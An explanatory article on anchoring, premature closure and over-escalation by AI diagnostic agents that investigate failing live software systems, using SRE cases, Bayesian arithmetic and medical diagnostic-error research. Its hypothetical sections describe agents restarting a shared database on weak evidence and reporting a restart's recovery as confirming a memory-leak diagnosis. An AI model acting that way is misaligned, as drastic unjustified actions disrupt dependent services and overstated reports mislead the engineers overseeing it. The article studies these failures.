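# Premature closure and anchoring in AI diagnostic agents working on live systems

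## Diagnosis by AI agents on running systems

A diagnostic agent is a large language model that chooses and runs queries and commands in a loop to find out why a computer system is failing. Such agents now share the work of on-call engineers, who answer alarms at any hour when an online service breaks. Some agents only report what they find, while others also restart servers, undo software releases or change settings. They work on live systems, which keep running and changing during the investigation, so the agent's own actions alter the system it is studying.

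An AI agent diagnosing a running system can make mistakes similar to those doctors make. It may settle on its first explanation, look mainly for evidence that fits, and intervene before the evidence justifies it. Two of these mistakes are called anchoring and premature closure, terms taken from research on diagnostic error among doctors. Understanding them in software requires some knowledge of how online services fail and how engineers investigate those failures.

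### How one fault becomes many symptoms

A modern online service usually consists of several programs. A shop might run one small service for its catalogue, another for the basket and a third for payments, each on its own servers and often with its own database. These services call one another over a network. In a customer statement published by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, an engineer at the US bank Capital One says that a single customer login involves hundreds of components managed by many teams.

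Because services wait for answers from one another, a fault in one spreads to others. InfoQ's *AI Root Cause Analysis Shifts from Model Reasoning to Context Engineering* describes a test in which Nikolay Sivko, an engineer at the monitoring company Coroot, deliberately delayed traffic between a catalogue service and its database. Queries slowed down, and the front end, the part that users' browsers connect to, began to return errors. The delayed link was the root cause, meaning the fault that started the failure. The errors that users saw were symptoms, two steps away from it. The recorded query times included time spent on the network, so anyone who started with them would have suspected the database. Such a signal is a distractor, meaning a true but irrelevant anomaly, or a misleading early cue, that points to a wrong diagnosis.

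The same symptom can also have several possible causes. In an example from AWS, a service that shortens web addresses suddenly slows down. The database may be limiting reads, the platform may have capped how many copies of the program can run at once, or someone may have set a timeout badly. Roy, Bansal and colleagues (2024) write in *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* that hardware failures, network trouble and software bugs can all look alike in an incident report, so engineers must first collect data that the report does not contain.

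Most of that data is telemetry, the logs, metrics and request traces that a system records about itself. Metrics are numbers tracked over time, such as errors per minute or memory in use, and they show when something changed and by how much. Logs record individual events and can show what one program was doing at a given moment. A trace follows a single request from service to service and shows how long it spent in each. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's guide for the engineers who keep its services running, recommends metrics as a place to start but warns that false correlations between graphs can mislead an investigation.

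### An investigation from alert to recovery

Roy and colleagues divide an incident into detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. Triage settles how serious the problem is and who should deal with it. Mitigation is any action that restores service, whether or not anyone knows the root cause. It requires a check afterwards that service has recovered. The stages do not always come in that order, as a case from Google's chapter shows.

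A team inside Google complained that response times and processor use had jumped for its application on App Engine, the company's hosting platform. Graphs confirmed that responses took nearly ten times as long as before. The engineers first checked the predictions of the two usual hypotheses, more traffic or a recent change to the system. They ruled out traffic because it had spiked only briefly, while the slowness lasted for days. They ruled out a recent change because the trouble had started on a Saturday, days after the last release, and other applications on the same infrastructure were fine.

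A developer then noticed that the slowdown had coincided with a rise in one database call, which often means that the database lacks a suitable index. The theory was plausible and the fix well known. The engineers traced individual requests to find out which index to add, and saw that images and other static files had slowed down too. A missing index could not explain this, because those files never touch the database, so they dropped the theory. They were partly lucky to discover this, since they had run the traces to apply the fix and not to test the theory.

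A gap of about a quarter of a second remained at the start of each request. Google's tracing tool records only calls between services, and the application made none in that interval. With the customer's public launch a week away, the engineers paused the investigation and recommended moving the application to machines with more processing power. Response times fell to an acceptable level, which confirmed that the mitigation worked, but the engineers still had not diagnosed the cause.

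The root cause, found later, was an old bug that a security scanner had triggered. The bug created thousands of access-control entries, and the application processed all of them on every request. Fixing the bug and deleting the entries restored normal speed. The engineers had seen an early clue, a small rise in database writes just before the slowdown, but had dismissed it as coincidence.

### The agent's loop and its permissions

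A diagnostic agent goes through much the same steps by alternating between writing text and using tools. Roy and colleagues built theirs on ReAct, a framework in which the model first writes a "thought", which is brief reasoning about what to find out next. It then names an action, such as a log search, and its input. Ordinary software runs the action and returns the result as an "observation", which the model reads before writing its next thought. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit, which was 20 rounds in Roy and colleagues' agent. The full record of reasoning, tool calls and results in one investigation is called the agent's trajectory.

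The sample trajectory in the paper is very short. The agent requests details of the incident, finds that a test scenario has failed, writes that it now knows the final answer, and names a failed task in that test as the likely root cause. This diagnosis does little more than restate the symptom. The example illustrates the format and is not a measurement, but it shows how easily an agent can move from an observation to a conclusion when the model itself determines when to stop investigating.

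InfoQ contrasts agents with fixed pipelines, in which conventional software first gathers and correlates the telemetry, and the model then reads one prepared summary. A model in such a pipeline can still misjudge the evidence, but it does not decide what to query. An agent does, so it can follow leads that the pipeline's designers did not anticipate, but it can also fail to look in the right place.

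The harm a wrong conclusion can do depends on what the agent is allowed to change. An agent with read-only access can only query telemetry and settings. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, customers can give the company's diagnostic agent either this level of access, called Reader, or a Privileged level with full operational access. A separate setting determines whether the agent must ask before acting. In Review mode, it proposes a change to the customer's cloud infrastructure and waits for a person to approve it, while in Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, although its incident response plans default to Autonomous.

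AWS took longer to let its agent change anything. AWS's *What's new* dates the feature to August 25, 2026, with read-only actions on by default and changes off by default. By December the agent, now called AWS Ops Agent, proposed an exact operation and the steps to reverse it. AWS promises that nothing runs until a person approves it.

How well human approval works as a check depends on what the approver can see. In Microsoft's sample approval request, the agent attributes an application's slowness to high memory use and proposes a restart, warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The request includes no other possible explanation and no reason for the high memory use. Someone who approves the restart based only on this request has not checked the diagnosis.

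### How widely companies use them

Microsoft's agent became generally available on March 10, 2026, and AWS's on March 31. By August, according to Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), the company's agent covered more than 3,000 of its internal services and had processed over 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention. The 50% figure is Microsoft's own and is a maximum, not an average.

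Use outside the vendors is substantial but far from universal. In Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), a survey of people who work on the reliability of online services, 18% said their organization had already implemented agents based on language models, for diagnosis or any other purpose, and 38% planned to within a year. Reported use also varies by role. NeuBird AI (2026), which sells a diagnostic agent, surveyed 1,039 operations professionals about problems with alerts and missed incidents, and 74% of executives but only 39% of engineers said their organization was actively using AI to address them. Counts of dedicated products also miss some use, because engineers can diagnose a failing system with an ordinary coding agent, which CNCF's *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026) recommends trying first.

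Practitioners are more wary of AI acting on its own than of AI giving advice. Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,300 practitioners, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. In the survey, 91% saw value in AI helping to find root causes, and 77% saw value in AI acting on its own. About 15% were sceptical of autonomous action, compared with 4 to 5% for the other uses.

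### Five ways to mishandle a hypothesis

In a hypothetical shop, a team installs a new version of the checkout service on half of its servers at 14:02. At 14:05 a reporting job starts and opens many connections to the payment database. At 14:10 customers' payments begin to time out. The new version may be faulty, or the reporting job may have used up the connections that checkout needs.

If the release caused the failure, servers still on the old version should work normally, whereas if the connections have run out, servers on both versions should fail. Comparing the two groups is therefore a discriminating test, a query whose likely results differ between the rival hypotheses. Searching the new servers' logs for timeouts is not a discriminating test if the chance of finding them is 95% under either hypothesis, because the ratio of the two chances is then 1 and finding timeouts does not change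 the odds.

*Anchoring* means giving an early hypothesis or piece of information more weight than the later evidence warrants. If the release and the reporting job are equally suspicious, an anchored agent blames whichever it reads about first. This can happen even if the agent goes on to compare the servers, accepts the result and makes no changes to the system in the meantime.

An agent can also correctly rate the two explanations as equally likely, then name the job as the root cause without running another query. This is *premature closure*, which means ending the search and accepting a diagnosis before the evidence is sufficient. In this case, no early cue has swayed the agent, and it has ignored no contrary evidence. The diagnosis may still be correct, so counting correct answers cannot by itself reveal premature closure.

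*Confirmation-seeking* is choosing queries whose expected results fit the favoured hypothesis but would fit its rivals equally well. Suppose an agent has slightly more reason to suspect the release than the job. It searches the new servers' logs for timeouts, then graphs their response times, then counts their failed payments. All three results fit either explanation. If the agent recognizes this, leaves its confidence unchanged and keeps looking, it has wasted time but has not overrated the evidence or stopped too soon.

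In *failure to update*, the agent keeps a hypothesis after seeing evidence that contradicts it. Suppose that after a dozen well-chosen queries, the job looks like the more likely cause. The agent then checks the connection count and finds that a third of the connections were free throughout. It writes that the counter must be lagging and keeps investigating with the job as its main hypothesis. Counters do lag, but the agent assumed this one was lagging when it should have checked. This isn't anchoring, because the hypothesis came late, or confirmation-seeking, because the query was a good one. It also isn't premature closure, because the agent is still investigating.

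The remaining behaviour, *over-escalation*, is taking an action more drastic, broader or earlier than the evidence for the diagnosis justifies. An agent might reasonably estimate a 60% chance that the job is the cause and plan further tests, yet restart the payment database before running them, cutting off every service that depends on it. Pausing the job would have tested the same idea with much less disruption.

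These five behaviours can reinforce one another, but they need different remedies. Removing an agent's permission to make changes prevents over-escalation but does not address the other four. A wrong diagnosis does not prove that any of them occurred, because the telemetry may have lacked the decisive fact. Hypothesis discipline is the opposite of all five. It means continuing to consider rival explanations, running tests that distinguish between them, revising the diagnosis when evidence contradicts it, and matching action to confidence.

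### Why a live system is not an exam question

Unlike an exam question, a live system can change during diagnosis, and its evidence arrives piece by piece, in an order that depends partly on what the agent asks. The agent therefore always has early evidence it could anchor on and must decide when to stop investigating. This also makes live diagnosis hard to test. Roy and colleagues point out that a realistic simulation would have to return results for the queries on many plausible lines of investigation, not just the best one.

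Queries take time, and some disturb what they measure. In an example from Google's chapter, switching on more detailed logging to investigate a slow service may slow it further, and the engineer can then no longer tell whether the fault is getting worse by itself or because of the logging. Giving a program more processors may speed it up but also make certain timing bugs more likely.

A restart interferes more thoroughly, because it clears the program's memory along with any evidence there of what filled it. It can also seem to confirm the agent's diagnosis. In Microsoft's example of Autonomous mode, the agent restarts a slow application and reports that memory use is back to normal. But a restart clears memory whether the cause was a leak, a burst of traffic or a bad setting, so the recovery is little evidence of which it was or whether the problem will soon return.

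Waiting for certainty also leaves customers without the service for longer. In a major outage, Google tells its engineers to get the system working as well as it can before they look for the root cause, for instance by diverting traffic away from a broken group of servers, and to save logs and other evidence where possible. Acting before the cause is known is therefore not a mistake in itself, since an engineer can divert the traffic and keep investigating without accepting any diagnosis. It is a mistake to restart the servers, see the graphs recover and file the case as a memory leak, because the recovery did not establish that cause.

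## When stopping an investigation early is a mistake

No investigation reaches complete certainty, so stopping early is a mistake only when continuing would have been worth the delay. Decision theory provides a way to judge this, using estimates of how likely each cause is and how much each action would help or harm.

### Revising beliefs with Bayes' rule

Suppose a checkout service slows down soon after a team installs a new version on half of its servers. Before looking at any telemetry, an agent assigns starting probabilities, or priors, of 0.6 to a bad deployment, 0.3 to exhausted database connections and 0.1 to an overloaded machine. The numbers in this example are hypothetical.

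Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise such estimates. For each hypothesis, the agent multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the new evidence if that hypothesis were true. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the revised probabilities add up to 1:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = (prior × likelihood) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses)

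The agent checks the error rate and finds that it has risen. The likelihood of a rise is 0.9 under a bad deployment, 0.9 under exhausted connections and 0.8 under an overloaded machine. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.54, 0.27 and 0.08, which add up to 0.89. The probability of a bad deployment therefore rises only from 0.6 to 0.54/0.89, or 0.61. The check provides almost no new information because the other two causes would produce errors about as often. The agent might still write that the errors confirm its suspicion, since a bad deployment would cause them.

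The agent then checks the servers still running the old version and finds that they are slow too. That would be very unlikely if the new version were causing the slowdown, but likely if the database had run out of connections. The probability of a bad deployment drops to 0.09, and the probability of exhausted connections rises to 0.78.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of more errors | Probability after the error check | Likelihood of slow old servers | Probability after the server comparison |
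|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad deployment | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Exhausted database connections | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Overloaded machine | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The two checks differ in their likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The odds started at 2 to 1 in favour of a bad deployment over exhausted connections. The rise in errors had a ratio of 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the odds stayed at 2 to 1. The slowness of the old servers had a ratio of 0.05/0.9, or 1/18, which changed the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of exhausted connections.

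Multiplying likelihoods like this is valid only if, under any given cause, one finding does not make the other more likely. Two graphs of the same timeouts, for example, should count only once. The list of hypotheses must also include the true cause. If it doesn't, the probabilities of the wrong causes will still add up to 1. In Google's App Engine case, the true cause was an old bug that a security scanner had triggered, and it was not among the causes the engineers usually suspected.

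### How sure an agent should be before it acts

Let p be the probability that a diagnosis is right. Let B be the benefit of acting on it if it is right, and C the harm of acting on it if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. The expected value of acting is pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive when p is greater than C/(B + C).

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this treatment threshold in 1975 for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of prescribing antibiotics for a sore throat that may be streptococcal. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) uses an equivalent formula, 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm.

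In the checkout example, the agent could undo the release (a rollback). Suppose this brings a benefit of 20 if the release is at fault and does harm of 10 if it is not, in a common unit such as thousands of dollars. The threshold is then 10/30, or 0.33. Restarting the database also brings a benefit of 20 if the connections are the problem, but a mistaken restart does harm of 60 because it interrupts every service that uses the database. Its threshold is 60/80, or 0.75. A probability of 0.61 would therefore justify a rollback but not a restart.

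The threshold falls as the failure gets worse. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, the threshold for treatment depends on the patient's condition, because withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill. If customers could not pay at all, a correct database restart might be worth 180, and the threshold would fall to 0.25 (60/240).

*A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi's commentary on the 1975 paper, sets out the model's simplifying assumptions. Two of them are that the patient has at most one illness and that an effective treatment exists. But computer systems can have two faults at once, and a rollback can fail even when the release is at fault. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) extends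 the model to treatments that sometimes fail. If a rollback of a faulty release works only 80% of the time and does harm of 10 the rest of the time, its average benefit falls from 20 to 14 and its threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.42.

The inputs are estimates, so it makes sense to vary them and see whether the decision changes. Rolling back at a probability of 0.61 is a robust decision, since the harm of a mistaken rollback would have to triple, from 10 to about 31, before the agent should hold back. The case for restarting the database is fragile. If an overloaded machine had a 0.7 chance of slowing the old servers instead of 0.5, the probability of exhausted connections would fall from 0.78 to just under 0.75, too low to justify a restart.

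### What one more query is worth

The treatment threshold applies when no further information is available. An agent on a live system can usually run another query, and the value of that query depends on how it might change the agent's decision.

After the error check, the probability of a bad deployment is 0.607, so rolling back immediately is worth 0.607 × 20 − 0.393 × 10, or 8.2. If the agent compares the servers first, it has a 65% chance of finding the old ones working normally. That result would raise the probability of a bad deployment to 0.88 and make a rollback worth 16.5. If the old servers are slow, which has a 35% chance, the agent leaves the release in place and gains nothing. Comparing first is therefore worth 0.65 × 16.5, or about 10.8, on average. This is about 2.6 more than rolling back immediately, so the comparison is worth making if the harm from the delay is less than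 that.

This calculation counts only the comparison's effect on the rollback decision. If the agent could also restart the database when the comparison pointed to a database fault, the comparison would be worth about 3.5.

A query can be relevant to a failure without being able to change the decision. The error check, for example, could not have changed the choice about the rollback. If errors had not risen, the probability of a bad deployment would have fallen to 0.55, and a rollback would still have been the better option.

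Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added tests to their model and derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. If comparing the servers adds 1 unit of delay, the agent should compare them when the probability of a bad deployment is between about 0.14 and 0.78, assuming the relative odds of the other two causes stay the same. With 5 units of delay, that range shrinks to almost nothing.

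Premature closure can therefore be defined as accepting a diagnosis when the benefit of an available query would have outweighed the burden of running it. The probability of the diagnosis is not enough to decide whether to stop. Stopping at 0.61 is a mistake if the comparison takes seconds, but may be right if it takes an hour.

### Wason's number task

People sometimes stop too soon even when another test would take very little effort. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, asked 29 psychology students to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and Wason told the students only that 2, 4, 6 fitted it. The students wrote their own sets, with their reasons for choosing them, and Wason said whether each set fitted. He told them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

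Many students guessed a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two, and tested it with sets like 6, 8, 10. These sets always fitted the real rule, because numbers that go up by two are also in increasing order. Only a set that broke the guessed rule, such as 2, 4, 7, could show that the guess was wrong. Six students got the rule right the first time they announced one, 22 got it wrong and one never announced a rule. The six had tried 8 sets on average, and the 22 had tried 3.7.

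Students also tended to keep their early ideas. In 18 of the 22 wrong announcements, the student's reason for choosing the first set became at least part of the announced rule. More than half the time, the first set a student tried after hearing that a rule was wrong still fitted that rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words.

Wason designed the task so that confirming evidence would almost certainly mislead, and he asked the students to use as few sets as possible, which may have encouraged them to stop early. The experiment shows that intelligent people can make this mistake, but not how often they make it in ordinary investigations.

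### Why looking for expected results can be sensible

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that Wason's students were using a generally sensible method on a task where it fails. This method, which they named the positive test strategy, tests a hypothesis on cases where it predicts an event will happen or where the event is known to have happened.

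A positive test, which tries a case that fits the hypothesis, can still prove the hypothesis wrong. Suppose a student guesses "numbers that go up by two" when the real rule is "consecutive even numbers". Trying 1, 3, 5 exposes the mistake because it fits the guess but breaks the real rule. Sets that break the guessed rule can't expose the mistake, because they all break the real rule too.

A positive test checks a case that the hypothesis picks out. Klayman and Ha showed that such a test is more likely to expose an error than checking a case the hypothesis excludes when the thing to be explained is rare and the hypothesis covers about the right number of cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 servers are failing, and an agent's hypothesis picks out 50 servers, 30 of them correctly. The other 20 it picks out are healthy, so checking one of the 50 at random has a 40% chance of revealing an error. Of the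 950 servers it excludes, 20 are failing, so checking one of those at random has only about a 2% chance.

The checkout failure is more like Wason's task. If the database has run out of connections, all the checkout servers are slow, but the bad-deployment hypothesis predicts slowness only in the half running the new version. Checking that half will never show that the hypothesis is wrong. The agent has to check the servers still running the old version, which should be working normally if the deployment is the cause.

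According to Klayman and Ha, the real fault is the "mistaking of nondiagnostic questions for diagnostic ones". They cite studies in which people had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert. Participants often chose to ask what the stranger would do to liven up a party, although introverts and extroverts give similar answers to that question.

An agent can measure how informative a question is by the average amount its answer will change the probability of a hypothesis, in either direction. For the probability of a bad deployment, this average is 0.012 for the error check and 0.36 for the server comparison, about 30 times as much. Klayman and Ha also showed that supporting and contrary results contribute equally to this average. An agent therefore needs a query whose result depends on which hypothesis is true, not necessarily one meant to refute its favourite hypothesis.

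Naming a rival hypothesis can make such queries easier to find. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment in which Tweney and colleagues repeated Wason's task but labelled each set "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying only whether it fitted the rule. Participants treated these as two separate rules, ran positive tests of both, and did much better than people given the original version.

### Anchoring as a way to save effort

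Some researchers defend anchoring on similar grounds. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. People who saw a higher number gave higher estimates. One explanation is that people started from the number on the wheel and didn't adjust far enough.

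Adjusting fully may not be worth the effort. Suppose someone's starting estimate is off by 32 points, each step of thinking halves the remaining error, and the effort of each step is as bad as 3 points of error. Error and effort together add up to 19 points after one step, 14 after two, 13 after three and 14 after four. It is best to stop after three steps, with 4 points of error remaining. If errors were four times as bad, it would be best to take five steps and reduce the error to 1 point.

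Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in two experiments. People adjusted less from the starting number when the penalty for taking time was higher, and more when the penalty for errors was higher, whether they had thought of the number themselves or received it from the experimenter. These results suggest that people adapt their effort to the penalties they face, so it may be reasonable to accept some anchoring in exchange for a quick answer. They do not show that the starting number was worth using, and estimating a quantity is simpler than finding the cause of a failure.

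Whether this defence could apply to a diagnostic agent depends on how much loss its next query would add. If the checkout failure causes 1 unit of loss a minute and comparing the servers takes ten seconds, the comparison adds about 0.2 units of loss and is worth 2.6, so saving effort would be a poor reason to skip it.

### Acting before the diagnosis is complete

By the same arithmetic, the agent should sometimes act immediately. If comparing the servers took five minutes, and each minute of delay did 1 unit of harm, the delay would do more harm than the comparison could be expected to prevent. The agent should then roll back at a probability of 0.61, even though it would be wrong about four times in ten. This is reasonable because a mistaken rollback does limited harm and the team can reinstall the new version afterwards.

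*Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020), written in collaboration with Google, recommends preparing for this. A generic mitigation helps with many kinds of failure, so engineers can use it without fully understanding what has gone wrong. Rollback is probably the most common, and others include adding capacity or moving traffic to a different site. Mace argues that building such tools is much easier than speeding up diagnosis.

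Some diagnosis is still necessary. In one of Mace's examples, a new release causes errors on a group of servers, so engineers move traffic away from that group. Half an hour later, the release reaches the next group and the same errors appear there. Mace also warns that many teams discover only during an outage that they have no safe way to roll back. A mistaken rollback may therefore do more harm than the agent assumes.

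A mitigation can also make an outage worse. When YouTube failed worldwide for fifteen minutes in 2016, engineers tried load shedding (deliberately dropping some requests to relieve an overloaded system), which caused a cascade of further failures. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues concluded in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* that engineers should take bigger risks only in more severe outages. The treatment threshold leads to the same advice, because the larger benefit of ending a severe outage can justify a larger possible harm.

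*You can't judge risk in hindsight* (2024), a reply to that article on the blog Surfing Complexity, asks how risky the load shedding seemed to the engineers when they chose it. The bad result does not prove that they made a bad decision. In the checkout example, an immediate rollback would be the wrong action 39% of the time, but it is still the right decision every time when the comparison takes too long. A fair assessment of an agent should therefore consider what it knew when it acted and what it could easily have found out.

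As with a restart, recovery after a rollback does not prove the diagnosis. Rolling back usually restarts the checkout program, which closes its database connections, so the service may recover even if exhausted connections were the problem.

Decision theory can identify a mistake given the probabilities and losses, but it cannot show how agents behave. An agent might state sensible probabilities and then take an action they do not support. Only experiments and records of real incidents can show whether language models test rules as Wason's students did, or how much harm agents cause by intervening too soon.

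## Studies of human diagnosticians

For about fifty years, psychologists and doctors have studied how people diagnose. Their work shows that premature closure is hard to measure, even when researchers can interview the person who may have made the mistake.

### Early hypotheses and missed ones

In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka studied doctors working through cases. The doctors formed a few hypotheses early and used them to decide what to ask next, rather than collecting all the evidence before interpreting it. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (Prakash, Bihari and colleagues, 2017) cites another finding from the book, that doctors rarely reject the correct diagnosis once they are considering it.

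Doctors need an early hypothesis to choose useful questions, so forming one is not a mistake in itself. Failing to consider the correct diagnosis at all may be the greater danger. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, two clinicians reviewed the records of 347 patients admitted to five Swiss hospitals in 2022 and found diagnostic errors in 52 cases (15%). In 40 of the 52, the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis, and in 31 they had failed to order appropriate tests.

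Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine*, analysed the causes of 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors involved injury, including 33 deaths. Seven were nobody's fault. In the other 93, the researchers counted 548 contributing factors, almost six per case.

Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the errors. System-related factors, such as inefficient procedures and poor communication, contributed to 65%. According to *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, 28% of the errors involved only cognitive factors, 19% involved only system-related factors and 7% were no-fault, so the remaining 46% must have involved both kinds of factor.

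Graber and colleagues studied 100 cases of diagnostic error and found that the most common single cause was premature closure, in which a doctor reaches an initial diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives. Lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause. But the study had no correct diagnoses for comparison, and doctors may also stop considering alternatives in most of the cases they get right. If closure is equally common in right and wrong diagnoses, finding it in a wrong one is no evidence that it caused the error.

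### A misleading clue, early or late

An experiment can avoid this problem by controlling what the doctor sees and when. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 12 written cases to 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Each student read four cases without a distractor, four with one at the beginning and four with one at the end. The researchers varied which cases had distractors from student to student, so nobody had to read the same case twice.

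In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer has persistent pain in the upper abdomen. The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis, which fits the patient's heavy drinking, irregular liver and spider-shaped blood vessels on the chest. The distractor is an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, which suggests that the cancer has returned.

The students read the patient's history, physical examination and laboratory results on separate screens, and the researchers recorded the time they spent on each. The students then gave their most likely diagnosis. Two experts scored each diagnosis as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0), and checked whether each wrong diagnosis was one the distractor suggested.

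| Average result | No distractor | Distractor at the beginning | Distractor at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Errors matching the distractor | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Seconds per word, whole case | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Seconds per word, physical examination | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

A distractor made the students much less accurate wherever it appeared. Accuracy was lowest when it came first, but the difference between early and late distractors was not statistically significant.

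The reading times were the new evidence. Students spent 11% less time per word on the whole case when the distractor came first, and 16% less on the physical examination. When it came last, their total reading time did not differ significantly from normal. Al Essa and colleagues had considered that a distractor might make two diagnoses compete, which should slow students down, or might lead students to accept one diagnosis early and pay less attention to the rest of the case. The faster reading fits the second explanation, though the researchers acknowledge that students might instead have been skimming for support for their first idea.

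Reading time is an indirect measure of closure. The students could not order tests or end the search early, because every case had the same three screens. The instructions may also have encouraged haste. They told students to imagine a busy emergency room and to work as quickly as possible without compromising accuracy, and they added that "the first impression is often correct".

Al Essa and colleagues argue that premature closure is not itself a bias. In their view, misleading information leads the doctor to an early hypothesis, the doctor becomes confident in it, and closure follows from that confidence. This is plausible, but they did not measure confidence, so their experiment does not test the role of confidence.

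*The stories the data can tell* (Norman, 2026), a commentary in the same journal, offers an explanation that doesn't involve bias. The student treats the distractor as another fact about the patient. Someone who has had prostate cancer is more likely to have it again, so a program that applied Bayes' rule would also raise the probability of that diagnosis. Norman used AI to model the cirrhosis case and confirmed this.

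This objection could explain the experiment's largest effect, the loss of accuracy when a case contained a distractor. It can't explain an effect of order, because Bayes' rule gives the same final answer whatever order the facts arrive in. The experiment is good evidence that distractors make students less accurate, but thin evidence that they do more harm when they come first. The accuracy scores for early and late distractors were only 0.06 apart, and the significant difference in reading time was between cases with an early distractor and cases with none.

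### What observers see and what doctors remember

Prakash and colleagues studied premature closure by reviewing 70 simulated emergencies from 2014, in which 25 doctors in their first year after qualifying treated a lifelike mannequin at an Australian hospital. Each simulated patient had fluid in the lungs, internal bleeding, an overdose of a narcotic painkiller or low blood sugar. Actors played the other staff and asked questions such as "what are you thinking?" to draw out the doctor's reasoning.

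Two specialists watched the recordings and completed a questionnaire about seven kinds of cognitive error, counting an error only if both agreed. They found premature closure in 78.6% of sessions and anchoring in 75.7%. The most common error, at 90%, was search satisfying, which means finding one problem and not looking for others. For example, a doctor might find one painkiller patch on an overdose patient and not check for a second.

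The raters found closure in 55 of the 70 sessions, yet the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57 sessions (85.1% of those with a recorded result). At least 42 sessions must therefore have had both. Some of that closure may have been harmless. For instance, a quick blood test can confirm low blood sugar, and a doctor who has the result may have little reason to list other explanations.

Doctors who anchored took longer to reach a diagnosis. But the study was a small pilot, and its two raters were also authors, one of whom knew all the research questions.

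Surveys rely on what doctors remember. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022) asked 130 physicians to describe their most memorable diagnostic error. The physicians attributed each error to an average of 3.08 biases, which they chose from a list of ten with explanations. They chose anchoring most often (60.0% of errors), followed by premature closure (58.5%).

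These percentages are lower than those from the simulations, but the two sets are not comparable. The Australian raters looked at every session, including those that ended well, whereas the Japanese physicians described only errors, some many years old. Neither study shows how often closure leads to a wrong diagnosis in ordinary practice.

Nearly half of the errors that physicians recalled in the survey happened in emergency departments. After adjustment for other factors, the odds that a physician blamed cognitive bias were about four times as high for errors in emergency care. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 13.6), and it concerns what physicians blamed, which may differ from what caused the errors.

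### Reviewers who know the outcome

Knowing that a diagnosis was wrong can change how someone judges the reasoning behind it. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and pick out any cognitive biases from a list. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and an error in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong.

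They also disagreed about which biases were present. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their scores for individual biases ranged from 0 to 0.044. One doctor might therefore see anchoring where another sees overconfidence or no bias.

This is a problem for any study that starts from known errors. The Japanese physicians found about three biases per error. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, 24 doctors in training reviewed their own cases and found an average of 3.7. Both figures are close to the 3.45 that Zwaan and colleagues recorded when the outcome implied an error. They recorded about half as many when the outcome implied a correct diagnosis, so a substantial part of these counts may come from reviewers knowing how the case ended.

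Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, is much better supported than many other biases. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a psychology review that found more than 800 published articles on it. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* found hindsight bias in judgements of short written cases and warns that a fuller record might make it worse. For example, a reviewer who knows that a patient had a heart attack may go back to the ECG and find a small irregularity that meant little at the time.

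Clearer criteria can at least improve agreement. The two raters in the Australian simulations trained together on ten recordings and discussed what each error would look like in each scenario. They agreed well on every error except overconfidence. Al Essa and colleagues used a narrower criterion, a list of the wrong diagnoses that each distractor would suggest, and their judges agreed closely. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is right, since hindsight can bias both raters, but drawing up a list in advance reduces that risk.

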